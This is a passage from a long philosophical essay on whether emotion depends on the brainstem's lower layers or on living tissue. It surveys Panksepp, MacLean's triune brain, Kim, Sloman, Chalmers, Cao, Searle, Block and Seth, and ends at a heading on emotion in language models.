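The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that nervous systems evolved by adding new layers on top of old ones. The British neurologist John Hughlings Jackson applied this idea to his patients. According to *An introduction to the life and work of John Hughlings Jackson*, he saw the nervous system as a hierarchy of three evolutionary levels, and disease as evolution in reverse, which he called dissolution. Damage to a high level takes away an ability but also releases lower levels that the high one had been holding back. Wiest (2012), in *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, gives the grasping reflex as an example. Newborn babies grip things automatically. The reflex fades as the frontal cortex matures, but it can return in adults with frontal injuries or Alzheimer's disease.

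Jackson's evidence shows that lower levels can work without higher ones. A returning reflex does not support the claim that higher levels cannot work without lower ones, which step 2 requires.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp developed a hierarchy of emotion with three levels. From experiments with electrical stimulation, he described seven emotional systems concentrated in the subcortex of mammals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. He capitalized the names to distinguish them from everyday words. In *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*, he calls these systems primary processes. Secondary processes are learning and memory, and tertiary processes are thought and deliberate control.

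In *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, Davis and Montag (2019) describe a person who disturbs a hornets' nest, runs away in fear, and afterwards remembers what the nest looked like and where it was. In Panksepp's terms, the flight is a primary process, the memory is a secondary one, and a later decision to take another path would be tertiary. Panksepp called the levels nested because each higher process incorporates lower ones and also influences them. For example, thinking about hornets can bring on the fear, and remembering that it is winter can calm it.

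Panksepp believed that primary processes are felt. *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 paper on psychiatry, keeps his three-level hierarchy but places the primary processes below awareness, so a person can accept the hierarchy without accepting his view that these processes are felt.

In *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, Solms and Panksepp suggest that all consciousness may depend on feelings, which evolved to tell animals what was good or bad for their survival. They sum up a conscious perception as "I feel like this about that". The feeling comes from the upper brainstem, and the cortex supplies the stable object that the feeling is about. Without a constant background of feeling, they write, conscious perceiving and thinking "would either not exist or would gradually decay".

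Stewart (2024) takes a version of the fourth step in *The human biological advantage over AI*, which appeared in *AI & Society* in 2025. Stewart argues that the central nervous system sets people apart from AI because it connects the mind to the body and the world. Evolution built it from the bottom up over more than three billion years. Stewart thinks that an AI without a living body that responds to danger could only imitate fear. An AI might become conscious, in the sense of being aware of itself and taking charge of its own future, but it would still feel nothing. Stewart also thinks that engineers could not manufacture a nervous system, because it has to grow from an embryo.

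Stewart's conclusion is narrower than step 4, since it rules out emotions in a machine but not every kind of mind. Stewart uses it to argue that humans should lead society, because only a being that can suffer fully understands why causing suffering is wrong. But mice and fish have central nervous systems too, so even if the argument works, the advantage is not specific to humans.

### The triune brain

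Step 1 is true in a loose sense, because our ancestors found food and avoided predators long before any of them could talk. But the best-known account of how the brain came to do more is wrong. The American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human brain is "triune", meaning three brains in one. In his account, a reptilian brain handles routine and instinct. An early mammalian brain, the limbic system, adds emotion and care for the young. The neocortex, which is largest in humans, adds reason and language. MacLean compared the three to "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and subjectivity.

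The astronomer Carl Sagan helped make the idea of the lizard brain famous. McGill University's *You do not have lizard brain* describes a study of 20 introductory psychology textbooks. Most mentioned brain evolution, and almost all of those taught some version of the idea.

Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, point out that specialists in the evolution of the nervous system long ago rejected the idea that evolution added new brain structures on top of old ones, each bringing more complex abilities. All vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, which differ in size and proportion. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is an altered snout rather than a new organ attached to an old one. Font, in *Reptiles*, writes that reptile brains have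 the same major subdivisions as those of other vertebrates.

The supposedly ancient parts have also changed. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports clusters of cells there that researchers have not seen in other species. Nor are functions divided among the parts as neatly as MacLean thought. Steffen and colleagues note that the hippocampus belongs to the limbic system but is mainly involved in memory, and that emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system.

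Panksepp knew that specialists had criticised the triune brain, but he still called it a "useful overview" in a passage that Wiest quotes. Much of his theory can hold even if the criticism is right. The circuits for rage and fear could be similar in all mammals, and essential to emotion, even if the cortex was not a late addition. But the criticism does defeat the inference that the lower parts must support everything else because they came first.

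That inference would be weak even if MacLean had been right about the history. Whales would not exist if their ancestors had not had legs, but a whale swims well without them. An old part can also come to depend on a newer one, as Merker thinks the adult brainstem depends on signals from the cortex. Establishing step 2 requires showing that the higher functions depend on the lower ones now.

Good evidence of this kind exists for one emotion. Davis and Montag describe experiments in which Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger made cats attack by electrically stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain. Stimulating the amygdala no longer caused an attack after damage to either of the two lower regions. Stimulating the hypothalamus still caused one after damage to the amygdala, but not after damage to the periaqueductal gray. Stimulating the periaqueductal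 gray still caused one after damage to either of the other regions. Some cats with small injuries in part of the periaqueductal gray no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it.

This is real dependence, in the direction that step 2 requires. But because the periaqueductal gray helps to organise the movements of attack, the cats may have lost only the ability to show their anger. All three regions lie beneath the cortex, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether thought or language depends on any of them.

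### Power supply, scaffold or source of values

In the summary of their paper, Solms and Panksepp call the feelings of the lower brain "energy" for higher consciousness, a "scaffolding" for building it and a code for "survival values". These three kinds of dependence lead to different conclusions about what would happen without the lower layers.

| What the lower layers provide | If an adult lost them | If someone built a mind without them |
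|---|---|---|
| Power | The mind would stop unless something else kept the cortex active | It would need another source of activity |
| A scaffold | Most of the mind would remain | It would need similar training, or a copy of the results |
| Values | Thinking might continue, but nothing would matter | It would need values from another source |

The evidence that the lower layers provide power is the strongest, since damage to the brainstem can cause a coma. But that does not justify the move from step 3 to step 4. A word processor relies on an operating system, such as Windows, to read the keyboard, reserve memory and save files, so it stops if the operating system stops. This doesn't show that it needs Windows in particular, because the same program can run on a different system that responds to its requests in the same way. Similarly, a person whose brainstem fails may lose their mind entirely,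 even if some other source of activity could in principle have kept it going.

The evidence for a scaffold comes mainly from development. Panksepp thought that the neocortex is close to a blank slate at birth and that the subcortex guides what it learns. Davis and Montag cite experiments in which surgeons redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, and that part learned to process sight. The experiments show that the young cortex is flexible, but not that emotion shapes it, since the new signals came from the eyes.

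A newly hatched chick prefers to look at things with the features of a face in the right places, probably because of a subcortical region called the optic tectum. This preference helps the chick find its mother, and its forebrain then learns what she looks like. Damage to parts of the forebrain impaired the learned preference but not the original one. To find out whether the tectum is needed only until the chick has learned to recognise its mother, an experimenter would have to damage it after that learning. If the chick could still see her properly and still preferred her, the learned preference would no longer depend on the tectum.

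Panksepp's group also tested whether play helps the frontal cortex to mature. Rats whose right frontal lobe was damaged soon after birth became unusually active and playful. An hour of play a day for a week made them calmer. The group suggested that play helps the higher brain areas to develop, but the rats may have been calmer because they had satisfied their urge to play. If the lower layers are a scaffold, step 3 is wrong about adults, who could lose those layers and keep what they had learned.

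Defenders of the layers argument have a better reply to the word processor example. The lower layers of the brain may supply what the higher ones are about, whereas Windows has nothing to do with what a letter says. Someone who dreads eviction has to understand leases and court orders, which no brainstem can do. But part of what makes eviction dreadful is the prospect of cold, hunger and separation from other people, and these matter to us because of needs that the subcortex helps to regulate.

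A chess program might have one part that lists the legal moves and another that scores the positions they lead to. Without the scoring part, the program could still list every legal move, but it would have no basis for choosing one over another. Solms and Panksepp think a person without feelings would be in a similar position, a "hapless zombie" unable to manage the basic tasks of life.

If they are right, the dependence is partly constitutive. An emotion is a response to something that matters to the creature, so a creature to which nothing mattered could not have one. This is the best reason to think the lower layers do more than keep the higher ones running, but it shows only that a mind with emotions needs some source of values. A programmer can replace the scoring part of a chess program with another, even one that rewards losing pieces, and the program will still have a basis for choosing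 moves. Similarly, a mind with different values from ours might still have emotions, though perhaps very different ones.

It is also unclear whether the higher layers can keep the values they have or need the lower layers to keep supplying them. A person who learned to care about justice through anger and pity might go on caring if those feelings disappeared. Solms and Panksepp suggest that thinking might "gradually decay", which implies that such concern would fade. Nobody can easily test this, because an adult who lost the upper brainstem would also lose consciousness.

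Stewart has two arguments against giving values to a machine. One is that a program could change its ethics in an instant, whereas evolution has written ours into our DNA. This might make a machine's values less reliable, but the machine would still have them. The other is that reproducing the evolution of our moral feelings would probably take a computer at least as large as the solar system, running for several hundred million years. But people can often copy a thing without repeating its history, as they do when they reprint a novel. Stewart would need to show that emotions are different because their history is part of what they are.

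### What emergence adds

People sometimes answer the layers argument by saying that the mind emerges from the brain and so goes beyond its primitive origins, but this confuses emergence with the relationship between neighbouring parts of the brain. Emergence relates a whole to its parts, as a tornado relates to the air in it. The brainstem and the cortex are both parts of the brain, so the cortex does not emerge from the brainstem. If human emotion emerges from anything, it emerges from the brainstem, the cortex and the body working together.

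The same confusion can make the layers argument look stronger than it is. Atoms can be called a lower level than brains, and no brain could survive losing them. But the brainstem is "lower" only in that it sits beneath the cortex and controls more basic functions. Whether a mind could do without it depends on what it does and whether anything else could do the same.

If emotion is weakly emergent, meaning that it follows from the parts of a creature and their organisation, then anything else with the relevant organisation would have it too. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, will appear whether a computer runs the game or someone moves counters on a board by hand.

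However, the relevant organisation may include details of the material. The surface tension of water also follows from its parts, but it depends on how water molecules attract one another, and counters on a board don't attract one another in this way. A person can therefore believe that emotion is weakly emergent and still doubt that a computer could have it, if they think emotion is more like surface tension than like a glider. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, think emotion is more like a glider.

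If feelings are strongly emergent, they do not follow even from complete knowledge of the brain, so some further law of nature must connect the two. The law might be that a certain organisation always produces a feeling, whatever it is made of, or that only living nerve cells do, in which case Stewart would be right about machines. Nobody could work out which law holds by studying how the parts interact. The only creatures we are confident have feelings are animals with both the organisation and the living cells, and they fit either law. Strong emergence therefore supports step 4 only if there is a separate reason to think the law depends on biology.

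### Kim's exclusion argument

An emotion could emerge from the brain and still have no effect. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this worry about all mental states that are supposed to depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Suppose a deer runs because it is afraid. Its leg muscles contract because nerve cells fire, and those cells fire because of earlier physical events. If these physical events are enough to make the deer run, the fear isn't needed to explain the running. The fear could be a second, independent cause, as when two bullets hit a target at once and either would have been enough. But it would be very strange if everything that people and animals did because of their emotions had two independent causes. Kim concluded, in what is known as the exclusion argument, that the fear must either be the same thing as the physical events or have no effect.

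Kim's own solution treats emotions and feelings differently. If being afraid just means being in a state with the typical causes and effects of fear, then this deer's fear is the activity of certain nerve cells, and it causes whatever that activity causes. Kim thought that most mental states could be explained in this way, but that the quality of an experience could not, because what fear feels like is not defined by its causes and effects. The feeling might therefore have no effects, even though the emotion does.

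In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), the British philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman replies to worries of this kind. He thinks they depend on treating causation as a fluid, so that if the physical events have all of it, none is left for anything else. He prefers to understand causes through statements about what would happen under various conditions, and several such statements can be true together. Poverty can cause theft even though neither is a concept in physics. Similarly, a chess program can make a piece move on the screen because it has found a checkmate, even though the electrical events in the computer are also enough to move it.

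On this account, fear makes the deer run because the deer would not have run without fear. It would probably still have run if slightly different nerve cells had produced the same fear, so fear may explain the running better than an exact list of the cells that fired.

Kim's supporters can object that such statements are sometimes true of things that cause nothing. If a car's shadow had not turned left, the car would not have turned left either, but the shadow doesn't steer the car. Fear looks more like a cause than the shadow does, because someone can move the shadow with a lamp without affecting the car, whereas any way of removing the deer's fear should also affect whether it runs. But any way of removing the fear also changes the deer's nerve cells, so no experiment could change one without the other to see which made the deer run.

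Even if Kim is right, his argument doesn't support the idea that the real causes lie in the lower layers of the brain. The nerve cells of the cortex are as physical as those of the brainstem, so if molecules make emotions redundant, they do so throughout the brain.

### Sloman's layers and the emotions that need them

The layers argument concerns what would be lost from the bottom of the mind, but Sloman's theory implies that some emotions would be lost from the top. He divides a mind into three layers by function. The reactive layer responds automatically to what is happening. The deliberative layer considers what might happen and makes plans. The third layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors and evaluates the other two and partly redirects them. A fast alarm system can also interrupt everything else when it detects a pattern that suggests danger or opportunity. It has no time to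 reason, so it makes mistakes, as when a deer frightens a walker.

| Emotion | Example | Layers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Sudden fright | Reactive |
| Secondary | Apprehension, relief | Reactive and deliberative |
| Tertiary | Grief, infatuation, humiliation | All three |

To be frightened, an animal needs only to detect a threat and respond. To feel relief, it must also be able to represent the bad thing that might have happened. Grief requires still more, because part of what Sloman means by grief is losing control of one's own thoughts. He suggests that a filter normally keeps interruptions from disturbing planning and reflection unless they are urgent or important enough. In intense grief the filter fails, so a bereaved man trying to read a contract cannot stop thinking about his wife. A creature that cannot direct its attention could not lose control in this way, though it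 could still be distressed.

If Sloman is right, emotion does not belong only to the primitive part of the mind. The children with hydranencephaly might have fear and delight but not humiliation, which requires a person to evaluate themselves. Sloman also says some secondary emotions involve changes in the body and others do not, so on his view James's thesis could hold for fright but not for every kind of apprehension.

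Sloman believes that the three layers probably evolved at different times, and he compares them with an earlier scheme of reptilian, old mammalian and new mammalian layers. But his account of emotion does not depend on this history, because he defines the layers by how they process information. They need not match three regions of the brain, and they could have evolved together. They are what programmers call a virtual machine, a system that can run on different kinds of hardware, as a word processor can. Sloman therefore rejects step 4, and thinks that a robot with all three layers could have many of the mental states that humans have. He also claims that once someone has described everything such a system does internally, it makes no sense to ask whether feeling is still missing, though anyone who takes strong emergence seriously would disagree.

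Sloman's theory is a proposal about design, not the result of an experiment. Whether a particular animal has a deliberative layer is a factual question, but he admits that neither its brain structure nor its behaviour will always answer it. The word "grief" may also refer to two different states. Panksepp put grief among the primary processes, because stimulating the subcortex makes young animals cry as they do when separated from their mothers. Sloman puts it in the highest layer. Panksepp may be describing distress at being alone, and Sloman an inability to stop thinking about someone who has died. A vole that kept abandoning a task after losing its partner would clearly have grief in Panksepp's sense. To show that it had grief in Sloman's sense, researchers would also need evidence that it had been trying to keep its mind on the task.

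## Whether emotion requires living tissue or only the right organisation

Sloman believes that the three layers of a mind could run on a robot's computer as well as on a brain. This view relies on functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Functionalists identify fear by what it does, as most people identify a mousetrap, whether it is a spring-loaded bar, a sticky board or a box with a trapdoor. But a metal that looks like gold and behaves like it in everyday use is still not gold unless it has the right atoms. People who think that only living things can have emotions treat emotion as more like gold.

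### Putnam and multiple realization

In 1967 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam challenged the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were a certain activity in human nerve cells, an octopus could be in pain only if the same activity occurred in its very different nervous system. Putnam thought it far more likely that the same mental state has a different physical basis in different creatures. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it became a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states.

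In *The Neuroscience of Emotion* (2018), the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson treat an emotion as a functional state that events or memories cause and that in turn alters attention, memory, the body and behaviour. To find such states, they look for features like persistence and scalability, which Anderson's laboratory studied in aggressive mice. Flies as well as people could have these features. Adolphs and Anderson treat conscious feeling as a separate question, so a scientist can accept their account of fear without deciding whether flies feel afraid.

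Philosophers dispute how often multiple realization occurs. Weiskopf (2020) compares early vision across species and argues that different physical mechanisms have converged on the same functions. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale suspect that such comparisons use a double standard, describing mental states more loosely than brains. If we describe pain loosely enough for a person and an octopus to share it, their brains may also look alike at that level of detail. A description detailed enough to tell the brains apart would probably also distinguish the two pains.

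The voles without an oxytocin receptor preferred their partners, as normal voles do, so they seem to have reached the same state by another route. But their bonds formed more slowly and they were friendlier to strangers, so on a stricter description the state was not quite the same. Both kinds of vole are also made of living cells. A function can be carried out in several ways and still be impossible in most materials, so the comparison doesn't show whether emotion requires living tissue.

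### Vaidya's argument that anger is a judgement

In *Can machines have emotions?*, the philosopher Anand Vaidya (2024) argues that a machine without feelings could still be angry, because anger is essentially a judgement. Vaidya thus rejects the first premise of the common argument that emotions require feelings, machines cannot feel, and machines therefore cannot have emotions. The claim covers even "dry" machines, which have no organic parts.

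Vaidya quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on the beliefs that anger involves. An angry person believes that someone has harmed them or something close to them, that the harm was serious and deliberate, and that punishment would be right. If they learn that it was an accident, their anger tends to fade. To show that these beliefs are enough for anger, Vaidya imagines a man called Carlos who has practised breathing exercises for years. When somebody wrongs Carlos, he can calm his body until he feels almost nothing, while keeping in mind that the person harmed him. He may act on that judgement later. Vaidya concludes that Carlos is still angry, and that anger therefore requires neither the feeling nor the bodily tension.

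A machine would then need only the ability to make the right judgement. Vaidya expects machines with general intelligence to have this ability, because they would have what Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, calls access consciousness. Information is conscious in this sense if a system can use it in reasoning, speech and action, whether or not the system experiences anything. However, Vaidya thinks rage, sympathy and compassion do require feeling, so a machine without feelings could be angry but not enraged.

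The obvious objection is that Carlos is no longer angry and merely remembers why he was. William James similarly said that rage without its bodily signs was only a cold judgement. Vaidya accepts that the theory allows anger in a person who feels nothing and whose body is completely calm, and does not find this absurd. A critic might say that Carlos's anger changes as his body calms down. Vaidya replies that we would then have to count a new kind of anger for every small drop in his heart rate. But the critic can say that the anger stays the same kind as it weakens, and then ends.

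Forgiveness suggests that anger is more than a judgement. A woman who forgives her brother for stealing from her may still believe that he did it on purpose, that it mattered and that he deserved to be punished. If she is no longer angry, her anger must have involved something besides those beliefs. Perhaps it was a readiness to dwell on the theft, to confront him and to see new insults in what he said. If emotion is defined as a state that changes attention, body, motivation and behaviour together, a judgement that changed none of these would not be anger.

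Vaidya's theory also gives an odd account of someone frightened on a bridge they know is safe. Vaidya says they may have the feelings typical of fear without fear itself, because they judge that there is nothing to fear. But if they grip the rail, stare at the drop and turn back, most people would say they are afraid.

The argument Vaidya opposes says that anything with emotions must have the *capacity* to feel. Carlos has that capacity even when he suppresses it, so his case doesn't show that a machine that had never felt anything could be angry. A functionalist can strengthen the case by adding the missing readiness, which can be described without mentioning living tissue. If a machine judged that someone had wronged it, and the judgement held its attention, changed its goals and made it quicker to retaliate, its state would do much more of what anger does.

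### Replacing cortisol one step at a time

Suppose that a woman's adrenal glands fail, as in Addison's disease, and that her doctors replace their function in stages. The first stage is standard treatment with hydrocortisone tablets, which contain the same molecule as the cortisol her glands used to make. She takes them at fixed times, though, so a fright brings no extra cortisol. A functionalist has some reason to object, since a hormone's timing is part of its function, but those who think that feeling requires life have none, because her brain and body are as alive as before.

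A pump with a sensor could restore the timing of cortisol release. Some people with diabetes already wear pumps that adjust their insulin according to a glucose sensor. Holding cortisol steady would not reproduce what an adrenal gland does, because cortisol normally rises after a fright. The sensor would have to detect the pituitary hormone that prompts healthy adrenals to make cortisol. The patient's cortisol could then rise and fall much as it used to, and the functionalist would have no remaining objection.

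Next, imagine that the doctors replace all her cortisol with tiny devices that switch on its receptors at the right moments. Matching cortisol's effects would be very hard. The synthetic steroid dexamethasone, for example, strongly activates one of cortisol's two main receptors but has little effect on the other. But if the devices worked perfectly, her cells would respond exactly as they had to the hormone. Only someone who thinks that cortisol is itself part of fear would have to say that her fear was now incomplete.

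Finally, the doctors replace the receiving cells, including those in her brain, with electronic parts that respond to the same signals in the same way. Most of the serious disagreement begins at this step.

| Position | Where it first objects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear consists partly of cortisol | Direct signal to the receptors | No cortisol remains |
| Functionalism | Tablets taken at fixed times | Cortisol no longer rises after a fright |
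| Only cells can do everything that cells do | Electronic cells | The parts would not really work in the same way |
| Feeling depends on how the brain carries out its functions | Electronic cells | The same result might come from the wrong mechanism |
| Feeling requires life | Electronic cells | The parts do not maintain themselves |
| Anger is a judgement | Nowhere, if she can still judge | Neither hormones nor feelings are essential to anger |

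The pump meets the requirements of every position in the table. Even those who tie emotion most closely to biology accept an artificial source of the hormone, as long as it reaches a living brain and body at the right time. "Just hormones" is therefore a poor summary of their view.

### Chalmers's gradual replacement

In 1995, David Chalmers used a thought experiment to argue that a silicon brain could be conscious. Engineers replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with silicon devices until no living nerve cells remain. Each device always gives the same output as the original cell for the same input. Since it affects its neighbours just as the old cell did, the person behaves exactly as before.

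If silicon could not support feeling, a frightened person whose brain cells were replaced one by one with silicon would have to lose their fear at some point. The fear might vanish when one particular cell was replaced, but it seems incredible that a single cell could matter so much. Or it might fade slowly while the person still insisted they were as terrified as ever. Chalmers found this almost as hard to believe, and concluded that experience depends on organisation and not on material. This is compatible with his belief that consciousness is strongly emergent, because he thinks the laws connecting brains to experience apply to any system with the right organisation.

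Block answers that the argument assumes its conclusion. If feeling does depend on the material, replacing the cells would change the person's feelings. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adds that the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. People often miss slow changes in a picture, although it is harder to believe that someone could fail to notice the loss of all their terror. The person's words cannot settle the matter, because the thought experiment stipulates that they will say the same things whatever happens to their feelings.

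The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that the engineers could carry out the replacement. A nerve cell's activity depends on its energy supply, the electric fields around it and very small differences in timing. Silicon parts would therefore work differently inside, and eventually the person would behave differently too. Chalmers's puzzle arises only if behaviour stays exactly the same while feeling disappears.

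### Cao on what a replacement cell would have to do

Rosa Cao develops this reply into an argument against easy multiple realization in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She accepts that function is what makes something a mind, but argues that few materials could perform the brain's functions. For example, the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, so a functionalist should allow for a green brain. But there may be no set of green materials that could do everything the brain does, in which case a working green brain is impossible.

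An electronic nerve cell that only sent and received electrical pulses would miss much of what a real one does. Nitric oxide, a gas that acts as a signal in the brain, passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement cell would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Astrocytes, star-shaped cells that biologists once thought mainly supported nerve cells, help to control how fruit flies startle. Seth mentions a study in which some of the pulses a nerve cell used for signalling also seemed to protect it from a build-up of harmful chemicals.

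Cao doubts that anyone could simulate a whole brain at the level of its proteins, because simulating how two proteins interact for less than a thousandth of a second already takes a great deal of computing. What a mental state does also depends on its speed, so a system that took an hour to work out that a car was coming would not have the same fear as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way.

Nothing in evolution requires function and material to stay separate, and some engineering experiments have shown how tangled they can become. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used an imitation of natural selection to find new layouts for reprogrammable computer chips. Some of the selected layouts worked only because of where their parts lay in relation to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to correct by testing chips in fridges set to different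 temperatures. But one chip may need a warm room to do a job that another chip could do in the cold. Likewise, the brain's reliance on nitric oxide shows how human fear works, but it does not rule out another mechanism that could do what fear does.

Whether emotion requires living tissue then depends on how much detail belongs to its function. If every chemical detail counted, no two people could share the same fear, and one person could hardly have the same fear twice, because living cells are always changing. Cao's argument is strongest for a complete human mind, with all its functions working together. She is more optimistic about machines that reproduce one narrow ability. Fear in the ordinary sense seems to lie between the two. It involves far more than recognising a face, but a mouse can have it, so it can't require everything that a human brain does.

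Cao also leaves open whether anything with exactly our organisation would be conscious. She claims that the engineers would fail, so she could agree with Chalmers about what would happen if they succeeded.

### Searle's room and Block's "meat machines"

John Searle, the American philosopher who introduced the term "biological naturalism", thought that running the right program would not be enough to produce a mind. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. He could hand out a note that said "I am terrified" in Chinese without being afraid or knowing what the note meant.

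Searle's Chinese room argument works better against judging emotion by words than against functionalism. Nothing in the room grabs the man's attention or prepares him to run when he passes the note out, so a functionalist can agree that the room contains no fear. Searle thought that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as the molecules in water make it liquid. He allowed that a machine made of another material might be conscious if it had the same power to cause consciousness, but he thought that running a program would not give it that power.

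Searle and his followers often compare a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make the computer wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator really does add. The question is whether emotion is more like rain or addition. In its effects on behaviour, emotion looks like addition, because a robot whose program goes into a state of alarm really does stop what it was doing and back away. That doesn't settle whether the robot feels alarmed. Defenders of simulation sometimes say that the storm would feel wet to a person inside the simulation, but Seth points out that this assumes the simulated person can feel.

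In his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, Block distinguishes a role, the job something does, from its realizer, whatever does that job. Electrical relays and mechanical gears, for example, can both realize addition. On the podcast Mindscape, he says consciousness may depend on the realizer as well as the role, but he does not think the material itself matters. Nerve cells work by moving charged atoms such as potassium and calcium, and he allows that cells made of another material might work by a similar mechanism. In the series of replacements, then, Block could accept electronic cells that worked enough like real ones but would doubt those that merely gave the same output. He presents his view as about as plausible as its rival and says he has no strong evidence for it.

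According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block suggests that the chemical signals between nerve cells could be important for consciousness because they allow one cell to inhibit another and because animals need them for learning. But he admits that some purely electrical connections also inhibit. The post objects, as the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau also has, that Block has not identified a mechanism crucial to consciousness. It also asks how anyone would know when they had found one.

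Suppose that two brains do exactly the same things, including talking about their feelings, but only one has the mechanism that Block's view says feeling requires. No test of behaviour could show that the other felt nothing. If the mechanism did change what people said or did, a functionalist could count that change as part of its functional role. Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar point in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* If the material matters to consciousness apart from any psychological difference it makes, then consciousness seems to have no psychological effect of its own. Block's view could still be true, but it would be very difficult to confirm.

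This question matters for animals as well as machines. Block notes that theories based on computation tend to favour AI over simple animals such as insects as candidates for consciousness, while theories based on biological mechanisms may do the reverse. Ants, for example, cannot talk about fear but have nerve cells much like ours.

### Seth on feeling and the living body

Seth goes further than Block and argues that probably only living things are conscious, though not all of them are. He starts from interoceptive inference, the theory that emotional feelings come from the brain's predictions about the body. Vision helps an animal find out what is in front of it, whereas predictions about blood pressure or temperature help keep its body within the limits that allow survival. Seth thinks emotional feelings therefore reflect how well the animal is staying alive, which is why they seem good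 or bad when the sight of a table usually does not.

Every living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself. A computer doesn't make itself either, and its programs are supposed to run the same way whatever happens to the hardware. Seth argues that a living brain has no clear level below which the material stops mattering.

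Seth links life and feeling through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how things continue to exist. An organism survives by staying in a small range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. According to the theory, it does this by reducing the difference between the states it expects and the signals it receives. Seth suggests that the chemistry that keeps a cell alive and the predictions that produce a feeling may be the same process at different scales. He acknowledges that scientists still dispute both the principle and this use of it.

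If Seth is right, the woman in the replacement series could lose her feelings when electronic parts replaced her cells, even if she behaved as before. But he doesn't insist that the parts be carbon-based. Parts that rebuilt and maintained themselves might count as alive in the relevant way, whatever their chemistry. He thinks a conscious machine would have to be a living one, though he calls his case "not watertight" and accepts that it could be wrong.

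Mice became more cautious when their hearts raced, and people with damaged nerves sometimes reported weaker feelings, so a scientist who ignored the body would understand human emotion badly. Seth calls this the easier claim to defend. The same evidence does little to support the much stronger claim that nothing could feel without being alive. Human feelings are largely about a living body, but this does not show that a living body has to produce them, since a thermometer can track a fever without having to regulate its own temperature.

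Seth also notes that every conscious system we know of is alive. But these systems share many other features, such as having evolved on Earth, and few people would conclude from that that a creature from elsewhere could not feel.

Published replies focus on the step from human biology to life in general. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes biological naturalism as a serious option but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If a non-living system had continuous electrical activity and precise timing, for example, those properties could not explain why only living things are conscious. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) accepts that simulated regulation differs physically from real regulation and that the difference could matter, but adds that the difference is not by itself a reason to think biology is necessary.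 The post on LessWrong uses one of Seth's arguments against him, claiming that the free energy principle makes consciousness in language models more likely. Language models do learn by reducing prediction errors, but they do not need to predict anything to stay in existence, and that need is what matters to Seth.

Seth has since joined some researchers with other views in trying to identify exactly where they disagree. Their paper, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), describes five levels at which a system's organisation might matter for consciousness, from outward behaviour, through computation and the causal structure of the hardware, to the self-maintaining organism and its interactions with its surroundings. They treat claims about material as limits on what could have the right organisation at each level. When they applied a statistical model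 to current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on which level they favoured and how they read the evidence. They warn that this range does not measure how likely consciousness is. It suggests, however, that better observations of machines will not end the argument while people disagree about which level counts.

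### Three claims about biology

People who say that emotion needs biology may mean that all emotion needs it, that feeling needs it, or that human-like emotion needs human-like biology. The arguments of Searle, Block and Seth are about feeling, and would apply to emotion as well only if every emotion had to be felt. James thought that it did, but Adolphs and Anderson disagree, as does anyone who thinks that a child without a cortex might be afraid without feeling fear.

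Another argument that emotion requires biology is that an emotion is a response to something that matters to the creature, and perhaps nothing can matter to a thing that has no life to lose. Some of Seth's allies say that living systems, unlike computers, have "skin in the game". This is a better argument than an appeal to hormones, because it concerns what makes a state an emotion. But its defenders need to explain why only survival can make things matter. Parents care about what will happen to their children after their own death, when their own survival is no longer at stake. A defender can answer that such concern grew out of biological needs, but that explains only where the concern came from. Some engineers have also built machines that must maintain certain internal conditions to keep working, which at least gives some reason to doubt that only living things have anything to lose.

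Whether feeling requires living tissue remains an open question. Chalmers's argument gives some reason to doubt that it does, and Seth's gives some reason to take the idea seriously, but each depends on a step that nobody knows how to test. A person can consistently believe that a machine might be afraid, in the sense that fear would organise what it noticed and did, and that the machine would feel nothing.

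The case that emotion requires biology is strongest for human-like emotion. Cao's argument suggests that a very close copy of a human fright, with all its effects on the body and brain, would need something very like our cells. But "human-like" is a matter of degree. A woman who takes hydrocortisone tablets has a slightly different stress response from most people's, and a man with a broken neck has a very different one, but both can have recognisably human fears. An octopus, with most of its nerve cells in its arms, is much further from us. If it is afraid of a shark, its fear may have little in common with ours beyond its trigger and the behaviour it causes.

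## Emotion representations in a language model

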